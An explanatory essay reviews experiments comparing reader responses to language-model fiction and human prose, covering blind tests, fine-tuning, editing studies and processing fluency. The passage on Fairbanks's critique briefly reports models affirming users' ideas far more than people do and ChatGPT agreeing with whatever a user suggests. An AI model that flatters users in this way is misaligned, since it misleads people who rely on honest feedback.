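# Do Readers Enjoy Prose Written by Language Models Less Than Human Prose, and Why Might They?

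## What is being compared, and how models come to write

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by making this prediction repeatedly. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, people have used LLMs to write letters, school essays, poems, short stories and novels. Researchers have run experiments on how readers respond to this prose, most of which compare short fiction by LLMs with prose by students, trained writers or famous authors.

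When people do not know who wrote a passage, many of them prefer a model's prose to a human's, even though many writers and critics think poorly of it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) quotes the novelist Vauhini Vara, who in 2023 found ChatGPT's voice "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat" and wanted the opposite from great characters, plots and endings. *Fabula* (2026), a paper on a story-writing tool built with working writers, lists similar complaints of repetition, clichés, little subtext, and endings that moralise. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a New York Times quiz of March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared human passages with AI ones, and 54% preferred the AI's. That margin is narrow, but if the prose were as lifeless as its critics find it, one would expect a clear majority to prefer the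 human passages.

Some researchers think model prose is weaker than human prose and that practised readers notice. Others think most readers like it as much as human prose, or more. A third group thinks readers want a human author whatever the text is like. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes sixteen experiments, with 27,491 participants in total, in which people rated the same text lower when they believed a machine had written it. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because the experiments measure different responses, use models of different ages and compare them with very different human writers.

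### Four kinds of reader response

Judged quality is how well written a reader thinks a text is. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured it by showing readers two excerpts and asking which was better written overall. Enjoyment is the pleasure of reading, and a reader can admire a well-made story but be bored by it. *I, ChatGPT* (Appel, Malecki and colleagues, 2025) measured enjoyment by asking how far readers agreed with statements such as "It was fun for me to read this text". Absorption, which psychologists also call narrative transportation, is the feeling of being drawn into a story. It is typically measured with statements such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". The fourth response is the wish to read on or to pay, which researchers can measure through behavior as well as self-reports.

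An experiment can find a difference in absorption but not in enjoyment. Appel and colleagues gave each of 380 German-speaking readers one story, written either by a university student or by ChatGPT, and didn't mention AI until the end. On a scale from 1 to 7, absorption averaged 4.90 for the students' stories and 4.65 for ChatGPT's. Enjoyment was practically the same, at 4.89 and 4.94, so a study that measured only enjoyment would have found no real difference. The gap in absorption is small, about a fifth of the usual spread between readers, and the statistical uncertainty around it extends almost to zero, so it is weak evidence on its own.

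Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, found a wider split between ratings and behaviour. They had GPT-4 write a story in the style of Jason Brown, led half of their 654 American participants to believe that Brown had written it, and told the other half that ChatGPT had. Halfway through the story, participants stated how much of a fifty-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. The researchers drew a price at random and released the ending only to those whose offer covered it, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The AI label lowered ratings of the story by 0.28 standard deviations, but the average offer of money, about 18 cents, differed by only 0.2 cents between the groups. Both groups read the same story, so the experiment measures the effect of the label and cannot show whether human or model stories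 are better. Participants had also already read half the story, and the label may matter more to people deciding whether to start one.

Outside the laboratory, there is some evidence that people want fiction from language models. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) analyzes over 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, more than a third of which involve fiction, including roleplay, fanfiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users account for much of this. Requests are also a poor guide to quality, since a person may ask for another version of a story because the earlier ones were bad.

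### Blind comparisons and odds ratios

In a blind comparison, readers judge texts without knowing who or what wrote them. In the most common form, a reader sees two texts side by side and must pick one, with the order shuffled so that position does not favour either. Chakrabarty and colleagues collected 10,920 such choices from 28 expert readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) level training in creative writing, and from 516 college graduates recruited online as general readers.

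Studies of this kind often give their results as odds ratios. Suppose that 100 readers each choose between a model's story and a person's, and 60 pick the model's. The odds that the model's story wins are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The odds that the person's story wins are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the first number divided by the second:

1.5 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 2.25

A ratio of 1 is a tie, a ratio above 1 favours the model, and a ratio below 1 favours the human. If only 40 of the 100 readers had picked the model's story, the ratio would have been about 0.44, an equally strong preference for the human's. Odds ratios make preferences look stronger than percentages do. The ratio of 2.25 here corresponds to 60 readers in 100 picking the model's story, and a ratio of 8.16 in one of Chakrabarty and colleagues' comparisons corresponds to the model winning 74% of the time.

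### From predicting words to answering requests

Developers first train a model on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of this text comes from the web, with books, academic papers and computer code added. As *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next at each point in a text. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In the paper's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 3% to "students", and smaller probabilities to thousands of other tokens.

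The result is a base model, which only continues text. It writes by picking one token, adding it to the text, and predicting again from the longer text, until it produces a stop signal or reaches a length limit.

How the model picks each token matters a good deal for style. Always taking the most likely token gives repetitive prose. Drawing tokens strictly according to their probabilities gives text that stops making sense, because there are so many unlikely tokens that some of them turn up often. Most systems therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing, with a setting called temperature. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. In Barolo's example, "participants" is about 2.7 times as likely as "students". At a temperature of 0.5 it is about 7 times as likely, and at 2 only about 1.6 times. A second setting, top-p, discards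 the least likely tokens. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), an experiment on 1,400 stories by models, used a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability.

A base model makes a poor assistant, since it may answer a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's process. Developers first train the base model on ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. Then they have it write its own responses, score these with a mix of reward signals, and adjust the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)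 calls the two stages instruction fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning. The second often relies on a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of several answers people would prefer. Its predictions are only a stand-in for what people actually want. Few of these signals have much to do with fiction, but the same training shapes the voice an assistant uses to tell stories.

People who find model prose weaker have offered three causes. The first is post-training, which may reward safe and predictable text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* compared models from the same families before and after post-training and found that their writing became more predictable. The second is that a model has no life or perception of the world to draw on, which researchers writing in Down To Earth count among the main weaknesses of AI storytelling. The third is that a model produces likely words in order,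 while a human writer plans, drafts and revises.

### Bare requests, careful prompts and fine-tuning

The same model can write very differently depending on the prompt. Appel and colleagues simply asked ChatGPT to write an entertaining story of no more than 400 words on a given subject, such as a creative saleswoman. Most casual users probably prompt it in a similar way.

Chakrabarty and colleagues prompted models far more carefully, asking for excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Each prompt included 20 sample excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. Five doctoral students in English literature helped prepare this material, which the human writers also received. This method of eliciting a style through instructions and examples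 alone, without changing the model, is called in-context prompting.

Fine-tuning changes the model by training it further on chosen texts. The researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, describe what happens in each passage, then trained a separate copy of it for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. They excluded the passages that the human writers had to emulate from the training material. Training and generation together cost a median of $81 per author.

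Expert readers strongly preferred the human excerpts to those of prompted models, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality. They preferred the fine-tuned models' excerpts to the human ones, with a ratio of 1.87. The two comparisons also differed in scope, since the first pooled three models over 50 authors and the second used only GPT-4o on 30. But for 24 of those 30 authors, fine-tuning raised the model's share of wins on quality among expert and general readers combined. A judgement about "AI writing" is therefore hard to use without knowing how the researchers obtained the text.

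### The human side of the comparison

The human writers vary at least as much. In Appel and colleagues' study, they were undergraduates who wrote for course credit and had 50 minutes. Chakrabarty and colleagues recruited 28 writers from leading MFA programmes, paid them $75 an excerpt and set no time limit. These writers are a much stronger comparison, though they were imitating someone else's voice, and a writer's best work is not usually an imitation. The same 28 people were also the expert readers, but they never judged their own excerpts.

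Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, brought together several earlier datasets, and four of them show how far results can swing:

| Human writers | Readers | Models | How often readers favoured the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average writers | Lay readers | BART, a small model fine-tuned for the task | 58% |
| Writing students | Literature students | 12 different LLMs | 23% |
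| The novelist Patricio Pron | Literary critics | GPT-4 | 13% |
| Authors of New Yorker stories | Critics and writers | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1.3 | 2% |

Better human writing surely explains some of the differences in the last column. But the readers also become more expert down the table, and the models change too, so we can't tell from the figures how much each factor contributes. Marco and colleagues also cite an experiment in which lay readers preferred AI texts even to Shakespeare's.

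For the New York Times quiz, Claude, Anthropic's assistant, chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions of them. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that not all the human samples are especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one at once. FlowingData (2026), a site about data and statistics, says that such short passages do not require sustained coherence, and that longer ones will probably favour human writers for now.

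### The models tested, 2022 to 2026

Models have changed quickly, and a study's publication date is a poor guide to which ones it used. For example, Appel and colleagues published a study in 2025 of stories that ChatGPT had written in September 2023. The main generations of models are as follows.

- 2022 to 2023: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. These wrote the ChatGPT stories in Appel and colleagues' experiment and most of the model texts in the two lowest rows of the table above. Abel and Johnson still used GPT-4 in December 2024.
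- 2024: GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May, along with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Chakrabarty and colleagues tested all three.
- 2025: GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August.
- Early 2026: the version of Claude in the New York Times quiz.
- Late 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. By then GPT-4o, the model behind the fine-tuning result, was two and a half years old.

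## The case that model prose is weaker

Critics object that model prose is predictable and thin on closer reading. Few think that models write badly in the ordinary sense. The grammar is sound, the images are vivid, and a page of the prose can pass for the work of a promising student. Vara's complaint about ChatGPT's polite, upbeat voice was an early version of the objection. Later critics have examined the prose sentence by sentence.

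### The likeliest choice at every level

Early in 2025, a former editor of a review of flash fiction (stories of a few hundred words) asked a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to write a story that might get into SmokeLong, a leading magazine for the form. The story opens with a woman called Clara, whose shadow has come loose from her feet. A critic's objections, sentence by sentence, are roughly as follows.

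- Clara finds the shadow under the kitchen table, coiled "like a serpent made of smoke". That is two images at once for a thing the reader has only just met.
- The shadow no longer copies her trembling hands as she pours coffee, or the palm she presses to her ribs. These are stock signs of distress and could belong to any grieving character.
- She tells it that it isn't "him", and it spreads into a man's outline. The shadow stands for grief, which is about the first thing a shadow would stand for.
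- She buried the man six months ago and "shoveled dirt over its echo". The shadow is now a sound, and the phrase has a sad ring but gives the reader nothing to picture.
- It pools in the cracks of the linoleum, so it is also a liquid.

After all this, the reader knows nothing about the dead man. The editor thought the model takes the most obvious option at every level, from theme to word choice. For contrast, the editor offered a SmokeLong story by Allison Field Bell, in which a woman keeps promising to move in with her girlfriend and then won't hold her hand as they pass a church. The passage conveys shame through the church, a street in Utah and people who look twice when the women kiss, and it leaves the reader to work out the rest without a grand metaphor.

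The editor would still have been content to see the DeepSeek story in an undergraduate class. The criticism is that such work is passable but forgettable.

Repeated phrases are easier to notice over many pages than on one. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts the stock phrases in *The Inner Life of an AI*, a book written by a language model. "Despite these challenges" appears 16 times and "I began to" more than 50. Both phrases are ordinary English, and a reader would see nothing wrong on any single page. An experiment that gives each person one short story, as Appel and colleagues' did, can't detect this kind of fault.

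### Prose with no train of thought

Eve Fairbanks, a writer and editor, makes a different complaint, mostly about essays, in The Atlantic's *The Biggest Tell That Something Was Written By AI* (2026). When people write, they stop, doubt themselves and go back. Fairbanks thinks getting stuck is useful because it often means the idea is wrong. She once tore up 90% of a book manuscript that had stalled, and thinks this made the book more honest. A model doesn't get stuck like this, and it tends to agree with whatever the user proposes. Fairbanks cites a March 2026 study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, in which leading models affirmed users' ideas 49% more than people do in conversation. She argues that the resulting writing "can't really be argued with" because there was no reasoning behind it.

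Fairbanks finds model text hard to edit because everything in it is off to the same degree, from the tone and word choices to the structure and facts, so an editor has nowhere to begin. A weak human draft usually has something sound to build on.

Her demonstration is a conversation with ChatGPT Pro. She asked whether it could demolish a bad argument about the stock market, and its answer mentioned market delusions wearing a "little tech-futurist hat". She asked why the hat was little, and ChatGPT replied that this made the delusion look like a raccoon with a conference badge. She then asked why it was a raccoon, and ChatGPT said that frogs have "existential agency" and raccoons have "logistical agency". It agreed when she suggested that the raccoon made no sense.

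The exchange is weaker evidence than it looks. As Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The LLM Style* points out, each answer was a fresh prediction of what text should follow the latest question, so we can't learn from the answers how the hat got into the first reply. Plenty of people would also invent a reason if pressed about a throwaway joke. According to the same post, model prose probably doesn't look strange to people who don't work with text for a living.

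Part of the complaint has firmer support. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a user study in which extensive use of LLMs led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Heavy users were also more likely to say their essay was less creative and not in their own voice. Models changed the meaning of text even when the researchers asked them only to correct the grammar. An essay that takes no side is hard to argue with, which is close to what Fairbanks describes. The finding about neutrality doesn't carry over easily to fiction, since a story can avoid taking sides and still be very good.

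### What eighteen writers changed

In the most systematic test of the critics' case, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (*Can AI writing be salvaged?*, 2025) had professional writers edit model prose and recorded every change.

They started from 1,057 paragraphs by human authors, 815 of them from fiction in The New Yorker and the rest from travel, food, advice and personal writing. GPT-4o turned each paragraph into a writing request, such as one for a sunset scene that moves into night. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B then each answered about a third of the requests, in paragraphs that averaged 205 words. The models were prompted to be original, to avoid clichés and ornamental language, and to aim for simplicity and subtext.

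To find out what was wrong with the results, the researchers first had eight writers from MFA programmes edit 200 paragraphs and label each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting fifty labels into seven categories, dropping any that fewer than four writers had used. Then 18 writers edited all 1,057 paragraphs using these categories. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and chose "other" only ten times.

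| Fault | What the model wrote | What the writer changed it to |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward word choice | The sky "seemed to hover" between dawn and dusk | It "hovered" |
| Poor sentence structure | A drunk friend laughs louder, "his words slurring together like a sloppy melody" | Several short sentences: he drinks more, he laughs more loudly, his words start to slur |
| Unnecessary exposition | An expressway looms, "a concrete behemoth that cast long shadows over the desolate landscape" | It "cast a long shadow" |
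| Cliché | The knowledge that she is alone settles over a woman "like a heavy blanket" | She is alone, and her mother will never come back |
| Lack of specific detail | A doctor's downfall begins with "whispered concerns among his colleagues" | The doctor is good with pain, whether from a torn tendon, a headache or a broken bone |
| Purple prose (overly ornate writing) | A mother's sobs leave "a residue of weary resilience" | "She cried without relief." |
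| Inconsistent tense | Snowflakes "began to drift" down | They "drifted" |

Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, sentence structure for 20%, exposition for 18%, cliché for 17%, and the other three categories for the rest. After editing each paragraph, the writers scored the original version from 1 to 10 without knowing which model had written it. All three models averaged 4.5 for fiction and between 5.0 and 5.2 for non-fiction. The models also tended to repeat the same wording. The word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of their paragraphs, and phrases like "a mix of" and "a sense of" were common in them but rare or absent in the human ones. The models wrote this way even though the prompt had warned against clichés.

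The design favours the critics in two ways. The writers knew that they were editing model text, and they did not edit the human originals in the same way. A paid editor will find something to change in almost any paragraph, and there is no count for human text to compare with the eight edits. The writers did tell the researchers that model text needed more changes than human text usually does, but that was an impression rather than a count.

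The writers' tastes also varied a good deal. Three of them edited the same 50 paragraphs, and one averaged 9.4 changes per paragraph while the others averaged 6.0 and 6.3. On a measure of overlap from 0 to 1, they scored 0.57 for marking the same text, but only 0.23 when they also had to give the same label for the problem. They could often agree that a phrase was wrong but not on why. For example, two of them marked a simile about numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle" as a cliché, and the third marked it as needless explanation.

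### When models do the editing

The researchers then had models edit their own paragraphs. Each model received a few examples of the writers' edits and marked the passages in its paragraph that needed work. It then rewrote each passage using 25 examples of how writers had fixed that kind of problem.

Twelve of the 18 writers ranked three versions of each paragraph: the original, the model's edit and a writer's edit. The versions were shuffled and unlabeled, and nobody judged a paragraph they had worked on before. Three writers ranked each of the 200 paragraphs, giving 600 rankings. The writer's edit came first 65% of the time and had an average rank of about 1.5, compared with 1.99 for the model's edit and 2.51 for the original.

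So editing by models helped, but less than editing by people. For half of the paragraphs, the researchers gave the model the passages that a human writer had marked instead of having it find weak phrases itself. The average rank was the same, at 1.99, which suggests that models can find weak phrases well enough but have more trouble replacing them.

Models were good at simplifying ornate phrases but poor at adding detail. In one paragraph, a noise keeps a woman awake and her irritation turns into "a strange, disconnected calm". The human editor added that the noise at least meant she wasn't the only one awake. The model kept the original sentence and had a "thump-thump-thump" lull her into a trance, which adds atmosphere but no new thought.

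Models may be worse at spotting large faults than weak phrases. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), Rashkin, Clark and colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately damaged 1,300 stories and had models comment on them. The comments were specific and mostly accurate, but the models often missed the biggest problem in the story. They also misjudged when to criticise and when to praise. This gives some support to Fairbanks's claim that models can't tell when a piece needs a complete rethink.

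All three models in the editing study date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with newer ones, so the evidence on whether the faults have lasted is patchy. *Fabula* describes models' creative writing as improving with each release. But a developer of the Olmo language models writes in Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid* that the usual chat style of GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and the large Qwen models is "a bit cringe", and blames post-training. Fairbanks, an editor, was still receiving recognisable model prose from professional writers in spring 2026, though she could count only the cases she spotted.

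### Less absorbing stories, with fewer pronouns

In most of the studies so far, experts wrote or judged the prose. Appel and colleagues' experiment with ordinary readers gives the critics some support. Its readers enjoyed ChatGPT's stories as much as the students' but found them slightly less absorbing. To find out why, the researchers used a program that measures what share of a story's words falls into each of various categories.

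Personal pronouns made up 11.4% of the words in the students' stories and 8.9% in ChatGPT's. The gap was widest for first-person words like "I" and "my", which made up 2.8% of the students' text and 0.2% of ChatGPT's. This suggests that ChatGPT hardly ever used a character as the narrator. ChatGPT also used more words for positive emotions (5.5% against 3.6%), which fits Vara's word "upbeat", though this made no measurable difference to absorption.

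Pronouns might matter because they tell a reader whose eyes to see through. In the data, each extra percentage point of pronouns went with about 0.07 more absorption on the seven-point scale. The stories that people read differed by about 2.55 points on average, so pronouns would account for

2.55 × 0.07 ≈ 0.18

of the total gap of 0.25. What remained was too small to distinguish from zero. The students' stories were also longer, at 406 words on average against 318, but length did not explain the gap.

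This is only a correlation, however, because nobody changed the pronouns in a story and measured the effect on readers. A first-person narrator usually brings private thoughts and a distinct voice, and readers may be responding to those rather than to the pronouns. The result is also an early one, from GPT-3.5, and a prompt that asked for a first-person narrator might have closed much of the gap.

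Readers rated ChatGPT's stories as no less novel than the students' (4.08 versus 3.99 out of 7), which goes against the critics. Someone who reads a single model story apparently doesn't find it predictable, but the critics have usually read dozens.

### Average output against the best human work

Critics often compare a model's first attempt with human work that editors have already selected. Another writer raised this objection to the flash-fiction editor's essay. A magazine like SmokeLong prints a few stories out of hundreds or thousands, and their authors have revised them heavily, while the DeepSeek model had one try at a short request. The phrase counts in the editing study also compare unedited model text with published prose, mostly from The New Yorker.

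The objector tried a more careful method with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model. The model read five published stories, listed twenty ideas, chose one, drafted it, then criticised and revised the draft line by line. The story was about a gardener who buries the townspeople's haunted keepsakes until the earth starts to give them back. The editor thought it no better than DeepSeek's because it was about grief again, with burial as the metaphor and a punchy last line. The objector answered that the theme came from the samples, since most of the five stories had been about death. When told to avoid death and grief, GPT-4.5 came up with a parking attendant who assigns spaces so that strangers will meet and fall in love.

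In June 2025, three months after the first essay, the editor tried Claude 4 Opus, a newer model from Anthropic, and had a change of mind. The editor asked for a story about a modern relationship, told the model to trust the reader and avoid clichés, and then asked for something sparer and happier. In the resulting story, a woman oversleeps, calls in sick and goes to a farmers' market with her partner. It ends with the flowers they bought in a vase. The editor liked that it ended on an image, where earlier models would have drawn a moral, but wanted to cut a line about how the man moved after his run. In the editor's view, a decent literary review might accept a very short story like this, but the best ones would not yet.

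This is good evidence that models can avoid the obvious when asked. It is weaker evidence of what they do by default, since the editor wrote both requests specifically to counter the model's habits. The literary magazine EPOCH, which disparages the models' default style, also accepts that generated text can stir real feeling in its editors.

How much the unequal comparison matters depends on the question. Critics are right to compare models with the best human writers if a reader is choosing between a model's stories and a good magazine. But testing whether models write better than most people requires a comparison with ordinary writers. A fair comparison with the best human work would also let an editor pick the best of a hundred model stories, as magazines do with human ones.

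Vara later ran a test that makes the critics' position harder to defend. According to Cooperman (2026), in *The Quiet Revolution That Is Rendering Us Illiterate*, she had the researchers behind the fine-tuning study train a model on her published work, and the model wrote its own versions of four passages from her unfinished novel. Vara preferred some of the model's passages to hers. She then showed both versions to friends without saying which was which, and several guessed wrong on all four. Some criticised her own prose, which they took for the model's, as "verbose and heavy on cliché". The test involved only a few friends and four passages, and the model had training that an ordinary chatbot lacks, so the result doesn't refute her 2023 complaint about the default voice. But some of her friends found the standard faults of model prose in a human novelist's work because they thought a machine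 had written it. The 18 writers in the editing study also knew they were correcting a machine's prose, which may have influenced some of their 8,035 edits.

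## The case that readers like model prose as much or more

Most short-story readers aren't looking for the faults an editor would mark. Several experiments have found that such readers rate a model's story as highly as a person's, or higher. People who rely on these experiments argue that critics have mistaken their own taste for everyone's, and that a story many people enjoy can't be as lifeless as the critics find it. They rarely argue that models write better than the best novelists.

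### Three human stories and three by ChatGPT

*Bot or not* (Sears and Weisberg, 2026), from Villanova University, is the most widely reported of these experiments. It compared three short stories by human authors with three that ChatGPT wrote on matching themes. Sears and Weisberg recruited 1,682 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research (an earlier draft of the paper had 1,498). They told half the readers that a person had written their story and the other half that ChatGPT had, so the label was often false. The readers then rated how good the story was and how much it absorbed them.

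Press reports disagree about how many stories each person read. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that everyone read all six, but the paper's abstract describes one story per reader, as does the fuller account in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. The difference matters because a person who reads all six may notice that three of them share a style, which a person who reads only one cannot do.

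Il Foglio reports that, on average, readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. Readers also rated a story higher when they thought a person had written it, and the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports the same effect for other creative writing. According to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), the highest ratings went to ChatGPT stories that the researchers had falsely labeled as human-written. The false label raised the ratings of these stories by about 3%.

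So the text seems to have mattered more than the label. If the average rating of a human story with an AI label is set at 100 and the two effects simply add up, a human story with an honest label would score about 103, a ChatGPT story with an honest label about 106, and a ChatGPT story with a human label about 109. Model stories would then stay ahead even if every reader knew who had written what. These figures are only rough, because the 3% label effect may not hold for the human stories and a percentage of a rating depends on where the scale starts.

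A gap of 6% or 8% is also small, and other experiments have found similar gaps in the other direction. In Appel and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's stories from 2023 scored about 5% lower than the students' on absorption. Accounts of the Villanova study don't specify which version of ChatGPT it used, so a better model may or may not explain the different result.

### Readers who guess wrong

Sears and Weisberg also ran two experiments with another 905 people, who each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and had to say which was which. About 40% got it right in one experiment and 52% in the other. Random guessing would give 50%.

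The 40% score probably isn't due to chance. If about 450 people took part in each experiment, random guessing would give a score between 45% and 55% about nineteen times out of twenty. The readers seem to have noticed a difference between the stories but mistaken the ChatGPT story for the human one. With so few stories, though, one ChatGPT story that happened to look very human could have pulled the score down by itself.

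People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed better than others, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, written for an association of self-published authors, concludes that there are real differences but that people who know literature well generally can't detect them. That goes a little too far, because both kinds of expertise were self-reported. Someone who claims expertise from reading many novels is not the same as the MFA-trained writers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, who strongly preferred human excerpts to those of prompted models.

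### A famous Italian, four fantasy writers and the poets

If the human stories in such a test are weak, the model's win means little. Some smaller tests have used well-known writers.

Farrell (2026), in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?*, gave 20 people three stories in Italian without telling them who or what wrote them. Alberto Moravia, one of the best-known Italian novelists of the twentieth century, wrote one, and GPT-4o wrote the other two. The AI stories received slightly higher ratings, and more readers preferred them.

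That result is weaker than it sounds. Two of the three stories were by the model, so if all 20 readers had picked a favourite at random, about 13 would have chosen an AI story. The ratings don't have this problem, but in a group of 20, two or three people who happen to dislike Moravia can shift the average a good deal. The study also used only one Moravia story, which can't represent his work, let alone Italian fiction. It does show that a famous writer's story has no great advantage once the name is removed.

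Fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test in August 2025. According to AI Central's *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors*, Lawrence and three other established professionals each wrote a very short story on the same subject, and the newly released GPT-5 wrote four more. Lawrence posted all eight on a blog and asked readers to rate each one and guess its author. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that readers could not reliably tell the AI stories from the human ones and rated the AI stories higher on average. Lawrence (2025) found the outcome grim, especially for new authors, and now doubts his old conviction that only a human could write a great book about human concerns.

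The stories were about 350 words long, which gave novelists who usually write books of several hundred pages little room for what they do best, a disadvantage a model doesn't have. Still, the test used professionals writing new fiction in their own voices and volunteer readers who like the genre, both of which academic tests often lack.

A 2024 study by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh had already found a similar result for poetry. GPT-3.5 imitated ten poets, from Chaucer to living writers, and 1,634 people read its poems mixed with the poets' own. They correctly judged whether a poem was by a person or the model 46.6% of the time, again a little worse than chance. *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets* (Gülen, 2024) reports that 696 other people then rated the poems for qualities such as beauty and emotional impact, and often favoured the AI poems over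 those of writers like Shakespeare and Plath.

Several earlier experiments had instead found that readers liked human poems better. In one of them, people could tell AI poems from human ones unless someone had first picked out the best AI poems. Porter and Machery used the first poems that ChatGPT produced, without picking the best, and these still did well against human poems that had survived for decades or centuries.

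At least one early test went the other way. In a study published in the Journal of Communication in September 2024, Chu and Liu gave people two versions of the same stories, one by a person and one by ChatGPT. According to the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI*, the ChatGPT versions were logical and coherent but less engaging. Two years later, Sears and Weisberg found the reverse. The two studies used different stories and human writers, and no one has run the same test on successive models, so it is unclear whether better models explain the change.

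### Why easier prose might win

Weisberg's explanation is that AI prose is "clearer, more direct and easier to process" than human prose. The ChatGPT stories in the Villanova study usually stated their themes outright, while the human stories left readers to infer them from what the characters said and did.

One explanation for why readers might like model prose is processing fluency, the psychological term for how easily a person takes something in. People tend to like a thing more when it takes less effort, and they don't always notice that the ease is the reason. By this account, a model writes in familiar phrases and makes its meaning plain, so the reader gets through the story smoothly and either credits the smoothness to the story's quality or feels it as being absorbed.

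*Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* describes an experiment in which people read pairs of texts, one human and one AI, and said which was easier to read. They picked the human text only about 30% of the time. They also tended to assume that the more readable text was the human one, which would explain how readers can score below 50% when they guess which text is human. Participants who were told after each pair whether they had guessed correctly partly gave up this assumption.

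Porter and Machery explained their poetry results in much the same way. They proposed that readers without training in poetry understood the AI poems immediately but mistook the difficulty of the human poems for incoherence, which they attributed to AI.

The size of the advantage varies, however. *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news* reports an experiment in which 140 journalism students in China and Vietnam rated news articles. They gave AI articles 5.55 for readability and human ones 5.43, a barely significant difference. They also rated AI articles slightly simpler (4.01 against 3.90), but that difference was not significant. The two gaps are nearly equal, and the second missed significance because the simplicity ratings were more scattered. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that AI prose is easier to read or simpler.

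Other findings fit less well with the explanation that readers prefer easier prose. *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation* (2024) found that non-experts' ratings of stories followed linguistic complexity, such as the number of words, while experts paid more attention to complexity of meaning. If ordinary readers simply wanted the least effort, they would probably favour short, plain stories. A longer story with clear sentences can still be easy to read, so the finding doesn't rule the explanation out, but being easier to read can't just mean being shorter. Appel and colleagues' result is a bigger problem, because readers found ChatGPT's stories slightly less absorbing even though they were shorter and presumably no harder to read.

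Weisberg's explanation also came after the results, and Sears and Weisberg did not vary ease on its own. The ChatGPT stories differed from the human ones in theme-stating, wording, plot and much else, any of which could have produced the higher ratings. A direct test would compare two versions of one story, identical except that one states its theme and the other implies it. The explanation would be well supported if readers preferred the explicit version whether a person or ChatGPT had written it.

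According to Il Foglio, Cameron Jones, a psychologist at Stony Brook University who was not involved in the study, attributes the appeal to how models learn. He says they come to resemble an average, accommodating person who can please almost anyone. Vara disliked a similar quality in ChatGPT's voice, but a large group of strangers judging a single story may well rate it highly if it offends none of them.

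The same goes for explicit themes. In the study by Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, professional writers made 8,035 edits, and 18% of them removed or changed unnecessary exposition. If Weisberg is right, that exposition is part of what general readers liked. Critics and readers may then agree about what the prose is like and disagree only about whether it is a fault. Asano and Bastos, in *How Creative is AI writing?*, saw something like this within a single group. They gave 58 people with creative-writing backgrounds the first halves of Japanese stories by human writers, followed by endings written by humans or AI. The AI endings were polished and accessible but lost some of the stories' stylistic expression.

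### Whether enjoyment settles the matter

Some people conclude from this that a text has done its job if readers enjoy it. Gulf Today's *AI will match human creativity for sure* (2025) asks why it should matter whether a story took months of painful revision or came from random selections that happened to produce a masterpiece. It borrows the logic of the Turing test, which a machine passes if an observer can't tell its answers from a person's. According to Il Foglio, the belief that a story is worth more because a life and hard work lie behind it is an aesthetic prejudice that is hard to recognise in oneself.

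The argument is strong against critics who say that model prose leaves readers cold, because that is a prediction about readers and the experiments test it fairly. The prediction has mostly failed with general readers and short texts. Weisberg says that "we assume creative writing requires uniquely human qualities", such as lived experience, and that this leads people to underestimate what AI can do. If a story needed lived experience to move people, the ChatGPT stories should have scored lower.

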